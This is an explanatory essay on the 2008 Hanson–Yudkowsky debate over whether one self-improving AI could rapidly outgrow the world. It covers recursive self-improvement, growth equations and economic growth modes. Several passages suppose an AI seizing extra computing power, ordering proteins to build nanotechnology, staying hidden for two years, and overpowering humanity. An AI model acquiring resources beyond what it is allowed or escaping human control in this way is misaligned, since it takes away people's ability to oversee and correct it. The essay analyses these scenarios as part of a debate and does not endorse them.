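# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff: how well each side met criticism, and which side deserved belief

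## The debate and the claim in dispute

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008, about what would happen once machines became generally intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that one AI could improve its own design so quickly that it would soon be more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Robin Hanson, an economist, also expected machine intelligence to transform the world quickly, but he thought that many firms, machines and people would share the growth. Yudkowsky called his scenario "foom", and people usually call the exchange the AI-foom debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts in a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013).

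### The two men and their blog

In 2008 Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He had trained in physics and philosophy and then spent nine years in computing research, where he wrote AI software, according to a proposal that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy later published. In an autobiography, Hanson recalls getting tenure in 2005, after senators had denounced his scheme for forecasting political events through trading. Tenure left him free to work on a wide range of topics, and in November 2006 he started writing at Overcoming Bias.

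PeerInfinity's reference entry *Overcoming Bias* describes the site as a group blog about systematic human mistakes and how to correct them, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main contributors. That subject made their disagreement awkward. Both men took seriously Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and their opinions are common knowledge between them. By their own standard, their continued disagreement meant there was a flaw in the reasoning of at least one of them, and several of the posts are attempts to identify it.

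Yudkowsky was a cofounder and research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit later renamed MIRI. The institute had a direct stake in the answer because its people hoped to build a self-improving AI. In June 2008 he wrote that "some of us want to intelligently design an intelligence" that could redesign itself down to its machine code. He wanted this to be a Friendly AI, one whose goals would stay good for humanity as it improved itself, and he expected less careful builders to produce an unfriendly one by default. If foom was likely, a small team with the right theory might settle the future of humanity, which gave donors a strong reason to fund it, but the same team would matter far less if growth was shared.

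Hanson also had a position to defend, though no organization depended on it. Since 1994 he had been writing about whole-brain emulations, or ems, which are scanned human brains run as software. He considered them the largest technological disruption he could foresee.

Two guests also contributed. Carl Shulman, later a well-known researcher on AI risk, argued in two posts that a government or group with a lead in ems, and firm control over them, could use them to impose a single authority on the world, so Hanson's scenario might end in the concentration of power that Hanson thought improbable. James Miller, an economist, wrote a post called "Billion Dollar Bots" and a useful comment about timing, which is discussed below with the question of routes.

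### What "foom" means

Yudkowsky stated the claim most plainly in "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December, nearly three weeks after the debate began. He thought a fast, local increase in capability was likely at some point in AI's development. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Foom" meant an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades. He thought this technology would probably include full molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. He suggested that an AI without hands might begin by ordering custom proteins over the Internet from a supplier with a seventy-two-hour turnaround.

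Ten days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky loosened the time limit. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky considered this whole range a narrow window, and thought that a foom, if it happened, would probably look fast to a human. But he wrote that his core argument would still hold if a foom took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard-of.

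They also differed over how much the AI would have to improve. Hanson guessed more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, in roughly a week. He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. A world of about ten billion people has ten orders of magnitude more of it than one person, and the AI would presumably start far below one person. Yudkowsky thought twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded wrong, except perhaps at the very end. He imagined that it would take some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before reaching nanotechnology, and then improve further.

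These corrections matter because people tend to reduce the claim to its most startling version. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) gave a weekend as his example of how long the AI would need. A weekend falls within "weeks or hours", but an objection to it does not refute the two-year version.

### Four questions in one claim

Hanson accepted some parts of the foom scenario and rejected others. He and Yudkowsky both expected the arrival of machine intelligence to be among the largest events in history, which set them apart from most economists and AI researchers of the time.

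They disagreed mildly about how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that programmers would write an intelligent machine directly, which Hanson called hand-coding. Hanson guessed that ems would come first. He took the slow progress of AI research at face value and accepted the view of most older researchers that success was many decades away, while trends in the relevant technologies suggested emulation in about two to six decades. The order affects the rest of the argument. Hanson pointed out that a hand-coded AI would have less of a hardware advantage over its rivals if it appeared in a world already full of ems. Miller commented that Hanson was talking about the period just after the first ems and Yudkowsky about the period after an AI had begun to improve itself, so both could be right if a long gap separated the two.

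Hanson also thought growth could become very fast. He had estimated from earlier economic transitions that the next one would take a few years at most, after which the economy might double every week to every month. An economy that doubles monthly grows about four-thousandfold in a year. He held this estimate loosely, as a reason to watch for such a change sometime in the next century. Yudkowsky's AI would grow even faster, but the objection that nothing grows that fast applies to Hanson's estimate as well as to foom.

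The remaining question is locality, meaning whether the burst of growth stays inside one AI or one project. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his claim and that Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson agreed, and in "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, he called locality the real point of disagreement. Locality matters greatly because if growth is distributed, each AI still has rivals, customers and suppliers, however fast the growth, and there is some hope that property and law will restrain it. If one AI outgrows everything else and needs nothing from anyone, only its values give it a reason to treat people as more than raw material.

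### Points of agreement, and two numbers

Hanson set down the common ground on 18 November in "Setting the Stage". As he understood it, he and Yudkowsky agreed on seven points:

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved thought already.
2. Hand-coding, based on a few big insights and many small ones, was a feasible approach, and so was the emulation of real brains.
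3. Machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, even though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
4. Many people said silly things about the subject, and it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, could be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
6. Long-term historical trends gave some indication of the future, but not a strong one.
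7. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly.

In his published reply, Yudkowsky corrected only who was credited with the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a smart machine makes itself smarter. He said the idea came from the mathematician I. J. Good and that many AI researchers believed something similar.

Hanson then said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

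The second figure is Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's estimate, and it is probably too low. On 1 December Yudkowsky called a fast, local increase "likely", which in ordinary English means more than one chance in two. Hanson's own figure of "less than 1%" applies only to a hand-coded AI making a jump that nobody sees coming. It excludes a two-year foom with visible early stages and a takeover by one group with a lead in ems, so it is not his estimate for every route to a single dominant power.

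The gap between their estimates, a factor of ten or more, mattered less in practice than its size suggests. A one percent chance of losing control of the future is still a large risk, and Hanson said repeatedly that someone should work on it and that he approved of Yudkowsky doing so. He objected to the share of attention it received, and compared it to global warming, which he considered a real problem that drew too much attention away from other future issues.

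### Dates and texts

The argument had started well before November. *[SEQ RERUN] A Premature Word on AI*, part of a later series that reran the old posts, gives 31 May 2008 as the date when Yudkowsky answered Hanson, Roger Schank (an AI researcher) and others who thought a friendly general AI was insurmountably hard. In June, Hanson published an article on the economics of such a transition in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and also wrote about it on the blog. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June with a first sketch of his theory, Hanson answered the same day, and both then left to travel. They also discussed the matter at a conference in Oxford.

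Hanson opened the debate proper on 12 November with a puzzle about an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until the firm can take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of doing this. On 22 November, the date given in *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*, he described the takeoff he considered most likely. By 7 December he was trying to wrap up because the discussion had taken more time than he could spare. The closing statements followed on 10 and 11 December. On 12 December both men published posts urging readers to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of later revival. The last exchange, on 15 December, was about what a person should do with unlimited power.

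Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion covered only locality, meaning whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as "Wednesday June 30", but the ebook gives June 29, which was the Wednesday. Econlib (2013) reported the ebook's release that September.

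The ebook is convenient, but its chapters are not all in chronological order. MIRI placed the two posts of 23 June directly after Hanson's "AI Go Foom", which summarized Yudkowsky's argument for him. Yudkowsky's June post came five months before that summary, but readers who skip the dates will take it for a reply. Hanson had already read and answered the post when he asked in November for a fuller case. MIRI also changed the post's title from "Optimization and the Singularity" to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Another chapter, Hanson's comparison of minds to cities, appears in the December sequence but dates from February 2010, so it should not be used to judge the 2008 debate.

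The ebook's date for "AI Go Foom", 10 November, is wrong, because Hanson begins that post by quoting "Setting the Stage", which he wrote on 18 November, and complaining that it had drawn no response. *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom* gives the original date as 19 November, so Hanson had waited about a day before complaining.

MIRI also left nearly all the comments out of the ebook, keeping only those by the authors and shortening some of them. The omitted comments include good objections from readers. Under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, one reader asks how Yudkowsky can say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months when he declines to make quantitative predictions. Another thinks that if an AI must first be able to rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. A reader needs those threads as well as the ebook to see what criticism was available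 to Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### Who engaged, and who was right

Asking who won the debate combines two questions. The first is whether each man engaged seriously with the other's criticism. The second is what an informed observer should have believed at the end of December 2008, having read the whole exchange but knowing nothing of later events.

The side that answered criticism better may not be the side that deserved belief, because most of the evidence about AI lay outside the exchange. Hanson based his low estimate partly on what AI researchers and growth economists generally thought, and their opinion carried the same weight whether or not he answered Yudkowsky well. Yudkowsky's claim would be true only if AI were hand-coded, rose very rapidly, and did so in one place. An observer could find that combination improbable even if Hanson had refuted none of its parts. A poorly defended claim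 can also deserve belief, since a careful reader can repair an argument that its author explained badly.

Poor engagement is some evidence against a debater, because someone who keeps avoiding an objection may have no answer to it. But he may also be short of time, as both Hanson and Yudkowsky said they were. An observer also did not have to side with either of them. Someone who put the chance of the sudden, unannounced takeover Hanson described at 4% would have disagreed with both of the figures Hanson gave.

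The audience vote at Jane Street did little to settle the dispute. Before the debate, 45 people favored Yudkowsky's side and 40 favored Hanson's; afterward the count was 32 to 33. Hanson wrote that his one-vote win probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates. The larger change was that twenty fewer people favored either side.

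## Yudkowsky's argument that one AI could outgrow the world

Yudkowsky never set out his whole argument in one place. He sketched it in June 2008 and then built it up over more than a dozen posts in November and December. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Intelligence and natural selection do the same kind of work. Both find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones, which Yudkowsky called optimization.
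2. Until now the optimizer itself has hardly changed, while its products have improved enormously.
3. An AI able to rewrite its own code would improve the optimizer too, and each gain would help it find the next.
4. Better mind designs do not become much harder to find on the way up to human level, or for some distance beyond it.
5. An AI that improves itself will therefore either stall or grow explosively. Steady growth at a pace humans could follow is unlikely.

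In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) simplified the argument to say that a machine can change more of itself than a brain can, so it must grow faster, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. Yudkowsky answered that his case rested on feedback. If a laborer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of its distance against time is a straight line, but if its speed depends on how far it has gone, the line becomes an exponential curve. He expected AI to speed up the history of life and technology in roughly this way.

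### An optimizer that hardly changes

Yudkowsky measured a mind by its optimization power, meaning its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If you jumble the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get a vehicle that travels, let alone one as good as the original. The fewer arrangements there are that work as well as the car, the more optimization it took to find its design. By this definition natural selection is an optimizer too, though it is mindless and needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

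He then distinguished the optimizer from the things it optimizes. A cat is far more complicated than the process that made it, which consists of mutation, recombination, reproduction and selection. That process ran for billions of years with only a handful of changes to how it worked, such as the invention of sex. Yudkowsky saw a similar pattern in human history. Writing and science made thinking more productive, but scientists have always had roughly the same brains as the first farmers. The discoverer of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, could not rewire his own brain to follow it.

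Hanson answered this sketch on the day it appeared, in a post called "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He reasoned that if changes to the optimizer matter most, growth should have sped up most sharply when such changes occurred. He took Yudkowsky to rank natural selection and human culture first, then cells, sex, writing and science, then all other innovations. Hanson found little support for this ranking in the fossil record. His source listed five dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them changed how selection worked, and none introduced a new optimizer.

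Recent history fit Yudkowsky's argument less well, because the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar factors, although only the first brought a new kind of optimizer. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson thought farming began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He attributed industry to networks of specialists rather than to scientific ways of thinking, which had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect.

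Yudkowsky admitted that farming had not crossed his mind when he thought of major innovations. He was trying to measure how fast new designs and knowledge appear, which population measures poorly. A wolf that burns more energy to hunt better may displace its rivals and still leave fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits is fixed. Farming mattered to him because it fed more brains and let some people specialize, which led to cities and writing. He also denied that his view was as simple as "meta-level determinism". Changes to the optimizer are rare, so most of history will consist of ordinary inventions that open the way to others.

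Hanson had a good reply, which was to ask why a future change to the optimizer should cause a speedup if past changes did not cause the past ones. Under Yudkowsky's defense, the history of farming and industry no longer counts against his theory, but it can't support the theory either. This leaves him with the more modest point that past growth rates may be a poor guide to a world where brains can be redesigned, because nobody had ever redesigned one.

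### What makes improvement speed up

In Yudkowsky's scheme, an optimizer's speed depends on its resources, its efficiency and its search neighborhood. Resources are the computing power, or the number of individuals, available for the search. Farming increased them by supporting more brains. Efficiency is how much useful search the optimizer gets from those resources. Sex made natural selection more efficient. The search neighborhood is the set of designs within reach of the current one, and speed depends on how many of them are better and by how much. The first cells opened a rich new neighborhood because chemicals enclosed together could specialize.

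Yudkowsky gave several reasons why progress might come in jumps. In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one, as farming led to food surpluses and then to full-time specialists. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics.

A cycle is a process whose output repeatedly becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on a number called k, the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. At k = 1.0006, Fermi's reactor doubled its output every two minutes. A reactor built with very slightly less material could have a k of 0.9994, and its reaction would die away, as it does whenever k is below 1. Yudkowsky also applied k loosely to self-improvement, as the number of further improvements that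 each improvement makes possible.

Yudkowsky reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that repeatedly rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. Suppose an AI stores its memories with a certain algorithm, and somebody asks it to write a better one. It can solve this like any other programming problem, install the new algorithm in itself, and tackle the next problem with a slightly better mind. A later analysis, Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the term to his 2001 work but uses it even where humans still do almost all of the work.

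Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, and it stalled in Yudkowsky's own examples. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more improvements, each further gain is a fifth of the one before (k = 0.2). The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It won a championship in a space-combat game without having played a human before, and then ran out of useful changes to make.

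Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart foresaw the future of computing quite accurately, but he did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's cycle of self-improvement was too weak. Cutting and pasting text saves retyping but doesn't help people have ideas, so an apparent gain of 20% might be only a 2% gain in the work that leads to further improvements. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it makes 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by only half a percent overall.

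Hanson doubted that recursion was special. Economies, he argued, are full of loops that do not make them explode. For example, cheaper transport enlarges markets, larger markets support more specialists, and some of those specialists improve transport. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about a friend who buys a bond and spends the interest. The friend has used his wealth to raise his income, but only once. To get compound growth, he must keep reinvesting the interest. This shifted the disagreement to how strong the loop was, and Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had no way to measure this outside a very simple model.

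### "Moore's Researchers"

Yudkowsky presented that model on 5 December in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. It starts from Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. In suitable units, computer speed after time t is e^t.

But the law could be about two different things. Speed might grow exponentially with the calendar, or with the amount of time that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. While the researchers are human the two cannot be told apart, since a year of calendar time gives each of them a year of work. They come apart if the researchers are emulated humans running on the chips they design. Let y be the total time that the researchers have experienced. Chip speed is now e^y, and chip speed is also the rate at which the researchers experience time. So

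dy/dt = e^y.

To solve this, rearrange it as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrate both sides. The result is e^(−y) = C − t, or

y = −ln(C − t),

where C depends on the starting point. With C = 1, y is 0 at the start, 0.69 at t = 0.5, 2.3 at t = 0.9 and 4.6 at t = 0.99. The chips are by then running at 2, 10 and 100 times their original speed. At t = 1 the formula gives infinity. If chips double in speed every eighteen months of research, one unit of t is about twenty-six months, so the whole explosion fits into a little over two years.

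Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and did not believe in the infinity, since physics limits computation. The scenario also left out what interested him most, because its researchers become faster but never smarter. He wanted it to show the difference between using computers and running on them. Given chips from six doublings ahead, the model's researchers would progress sixty-four times as fast. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's human engineers, given computers from ten years ahead, would double chip speed in perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen. Readers disputed this guess in the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*. One argued that engineers could hardly design the newest chips without current computers to simulate them, and another thought the bottleneck was getting the smaller circuits to work reliably.

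Hanson objected that the model left out factors found in even the simplest growth models. Economists normally treat labor as a single quantity that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed. A model that varies only speed holds everything else constant. Yudkowsky had a fair answer to part of this. A computer one hundred times as fast can run one hundred times as many researchers or the same number one hundred times as fast, and its owner will choose whichever works better, so counting speed alone understates the benefit. But his answer does not cover chip factories, materials and experiments, which would also have to speed up, and the model assumes that they do.

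Moravec (1999), a roboticist, had derived the same equation nine years earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, from the assumption that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. He thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how many still led to infinity in a finite time. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he let speed rise in proportion to knowledge, and it still reached infinity when he let speed rise with the square of knowledge.

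### Does growth have to fizzle or explode?

Moravec's experiment suggests a general test of Yudkowsky's fifth step. Let y now stand for an AI's capability, and suppose that it improves at the rate dy/dt = y^p. The exponent p says how much each gain helps with the next. If p is 1, an AI twice as capable improves twice as fast. If p is below 1 the returns diminish, and if p is above 1 they increase. Starting from y = 1, the solutions are:

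| p | Solution | y at t = 1 | y at t = 5 | y at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 2.25 | 12.3 | 36 |
| 0.9 | (1 + t/10)^10 | 2.59 | 57.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | (1 − t/10)^(−10) | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite | – | – |

Yudkowsky wrote that growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns to get through a narrow "soft-takeoff keyhole". The table supports him in one respect, since only p = 1 gives steady exponential growth forever. With any higher p, growth reaches infinity in a finite time or, in practice, runs into a physical limit.

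In two other respects it does not. An AI with p below 1 keeps growing without bound, though each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0.9 it becomes a thousand times as capable in the time that p = 1.1 takes to explode. And at t = 1 the three middle rows differ by only about a tenth, so growth anywhere in that range would look roughly exponential for the first doubling or two. For growth to fizzle, returns must fall much more steeply. If each gain makes the next exponentially harder, so that dy/dt = e^(−y), an AI starting from zero takes until t = 100 to reach 4.6, a level the Moore's Researchers reached before t = 1.

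The equation also doesn't specify how long a unit of t lasts, so the dispute over diminishing returns matters but cannot settle the dispute over speed. An AI with diminishing returns and very fast hardware could far surpass humans without ever exploding in the mathematical sense, while an AI with increasing returns might spend decades on the flat part of its curve.

A post from Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, used computer chess as a model for judging which exponent is realistic. Extra computing power adds less and less skill in chess, and if an AI's rate of improvement follows only the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. *The Curve of Capability* reports the same pattern in chess and Go, where each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points. But the gain also depends on the program.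 Some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s gained nothing from faster machines, before a new search method put Go on the same curve as chess. Yudkowsky had made a related point about chess in 2008. A machine that searches through raw moves gains little from extra effort, while a player who understands the game's regularities gains more. He expected a self-improving AI to fall somewhere between the two.

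Yudkowsky's main reason for dismissing a gradual takeoff was historical. Constant pressure from natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and human brains, while staying roughly the same, had then improved technology exponentially. If technology began to improve the intelligence that produced it, he could not see how progress would stay at a pace comfortable for humans.

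Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that in a real economy dozens of factors develop together, and many of them speed each other's growth. The result is usually exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can build a model that predicts explosive growth by picking two factors that help each other and ignoring the rest, along with diminishing returns. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" he imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that they predict either almost no sales or billions in profit. Investors would still be right to doubt the billions, however large a share of the models predicted them, because so few companies ever earn that much.

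Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would make little progress. But he blamed much of the slowing in human economies on bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, none of which need affect a single mind. Hanson replied that diminishing returns have a more basic cause, which is that people make the easiest improvements first. An AI redesigning itself would presumably also start with the easiest ones.

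Hanson's objection seriously weakens the fifth step. The world economy has long reinvested its own output, yet it has stayed close to p = 1 for long periods, which should be rare if the range of exponents that gives steady growth is as narrow as Yudkowsky believed. He could still say that the economy was held back because human brains stayed the same. That is a reason to expect a higher exponent from self-improving AI, but it does not show that the exponent would be above 1. Yudkowsky himself named the returns on reinvested cognitive work as the key issue in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013), and noted how little formal work anyone had done on the intelligence explosion.

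Still, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", on 3 December, he listed things that should not happen if he was right. A crude AI should not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers also should not be able to push an AI smoothly through human level to somewhat past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. He allowed for a smooth climb to the level of an average human, but thought it unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him.

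### Chimpanzees, transistors and human error

Yudkowsky took most of his evidence for the fourth step, that returns hold up at least to human level, from human evolution. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but the two species share some 95% of their DNA and have much the same brain anatomy. Yet only humans build a technological civilization. If better minds became rapidly harder to make near this level, evolution should have needed vastly larger brains or vastly more time to produce humans. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size in the human line grew about fivefold in five million years, and Yudkowsky asked readers to compare that with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

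The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is probably Yudkowsky's best evidence, because it concerns real minds, but it is weaker than it first looks. Much of the gap between a modern city and a troop of chimpanzees comes from knowledge that humans have accumulated over generations through language and writing, so the gap is a poor measure of what a somewhat better brain can do on its own. Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison only "lightly suggests" a sharp threshold in intelligence, and that it might not apply to AIs that programmers build. Hanson thought the fourfold difference in brain size fell far short of proving constant returns and asked whether any published research supported the claim. Yudkowsky knew of none. Days later, Hanson wrote that he still did not understand the argument.

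The evidence from hardware is more solid. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 performed two billion steps a second. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concluded that physics should allow a brain to run a million times faster without shrinking or cooling it, which would let it do a year of thinking in about half a minute.

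Yudkowsky argued that spare hardware could also matter before an AI became very clever. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements would take fifty years. It then rents or seizes ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would also run on the larger machine. He called this kind of unused reserve a resource overhang.

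Yudkowsky also argued that humans were presumably close to the least intelligent creatures able to start a technological civilization, because if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, civilization would have begun at that lower level. He saw no sign that human intelligence was a natural ceiling. He pointed to known flaws in human thinking, such as scientists spending much of their effort chasing false leads and clinging to silly ideas, and guessed that correcting such flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold.

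Hanson did not see how this followed. A person can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. He accepted that a process as stupid as evolution had probably left substantial improvements in the design of minds still to be found, but he wanted evidence that anyone, or any AI, could find many powerful ones quickly. This is the weakest point in Yudkowsky's case. Our slow neurons and bad reasoning show that much better minds are possible, but the speed of a foom depends on how much work it takes to get from one improvement to the next, and Yudkowsky had little evidence about that beyond the example of chimpanzees. Hanson suspected that progress would come mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which bears on whether one project could get far ahead.

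### The antiprediction about time

Yudkowsky defended the timescale of weeks with what he called an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a small set of outcomes. He gave the example of a man who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty–fifty because he would either win or not. "You won't win" sounds like a confident forecast to him, although it follows from giving every ticket an equal chance.

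Yudkowsky argued that people make the same mistake about time when they assume that an AI's rise must take between a week and a century. That range spans only about four powers of ten in processor steps, and nothing about computers makes it especially likely. He concluded that an AI that foomed would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and that a slower AI would lose to a faster one.

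The conclusion depends heavily on the range of times one starts with. Yudkowsky mentioned the scale from the Planck time, a tiny unit of time used in physics, to the age of the universe. The stretch from a week to a century takes up only 6% of that scale, which covers about sixty-one powers of ten. But nobody thinks an AI could redesign itself in a trillionth of a second. If the range runs from one second to a million years, the same stretch takes up more than a quarter of it.

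Another reason to expect human timescales is that an AI that must wait for laboratories, factories or deliveries can move only as fast as they do. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI had to wait for mail-order proteins, though he admitted that this version of the story was naive. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

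### How much growth, and how fast

Hanson's estimate of twenty orders of magnitude in a week comes from his post of 10 December, "What Core Argument?". Twenty orders of magnitude is about sixty-six doublings, slightly more than the sixty he gave, so the AI would have to double its capability every two and a half hours. Hanson wrote that this went far beyond the usual historical comparisons. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and of human minds, but Hanson saw no reason to accept those as the right cases.

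Yudkowsky's correction makes the claim much less extreme. He allowed years before the critical point because programmers would have to improve the AI themselves. A young AI working on itself alone would stall almost immediately. The critical point would come when the AI could keep improving itself, probably well before it could write its own textbook on AI theory. The two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology are only about seven to twenty doublings. In the two-year version of a foom, twenty doublings would mean one every five weeks.

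Even Hanson's full sixty-six doublings, spread over two years, come to one every eleven days. He thought the whole world economy could double that often, so he could not reject a two-year foom as too fast. He could still object that a single project would have to keep up this pace for two years while the rest of the world grew at roughly its old rate.

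## Hanson's argument that growth would be shared

Hanson's reasons for doubting a local foom came from the economics of innovation and from his own years of writing AI software, and he scattered them over about a dozen short posts. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Sudden, lasting jumps in the growth rate are very rare.
2. The pioneers of farming and industry kept less of the gain than the first humans did, because others could copy them.
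3. Most innovation consists of many small improvements by many builders and users.
4. A capable mind needs a huge stock of knowledge as well as a good design, and one team cannot quickly build up that stock alone.
5. Trade, common standards and leaks spread knowledge and improvements among rivals.
6. A whole industry of AIs might therefore grow very fast, but no single project would get far ahead of the rest.

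An economist at Econlib accepted the conclusion in 2013 and was surprised only that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. Yudkowsky replied to each of the first five steps and argued that people could lose everything even if the sixth was true.

### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world product, the total output of the human economy, over two million years. He found long periods of steady doubling with much shorter transitions between them, and he called each period a growth mode. He also counted an earlier period in which the largest animal brains grew. His figures are roughly these:

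| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Humans (hunting) | 2 million years ago | 230,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |

The industrial doubling time may still be changing. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimated that the economy was slowly approaching a true industrial doubling time of about six years, which would be 150 times faster than farming. If growth then sped up by another 60 to 250 times, the economy would double every nine days to five weeks, close to the week to a month that he forecast in 2008.

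Hanson estimated when the next transition would come from how much the economy grew in each earlier mode. The human and farming modes each multiplied world product by a few hundred, which takes eight or nine doublings. At six to fifteen years per doubling, industry would complete that many in roughly 50 to 135 years. Hanson therefore thought in 2008 that the next transition was perhaps already overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century.

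Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time varied. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of his paper, he gives a figure in days and claims only that the data "weakly suggests" it. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between 1/4 and 1/2. With that much doubt about the pattern, the growth modes cannot support an estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover, so that estimate has to rest on his other premises.

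The data are also thin. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Few others had worked on the question, and a note on historical growth at Cold Takes describes his paper as the main attempt its author knows of. Open Philanthropy later interpreted the same long history as growth speeding up, on average, as the economy got bigger. If the speedup is continuous, there is no typical jump to extrapolate from.

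Doubling times also don't show who receives the gains, so Hanson compared how the pioneers of each change fared against everyone else. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out all trace of any others, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Early farmers and early industrialists had much smaller leads. Hanson attributed this to information having leaked more easily over time. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind human brains, but one farmer can copy another by watching. He thought the leading nation in the next transition might at most dominate the world as Britain once did.

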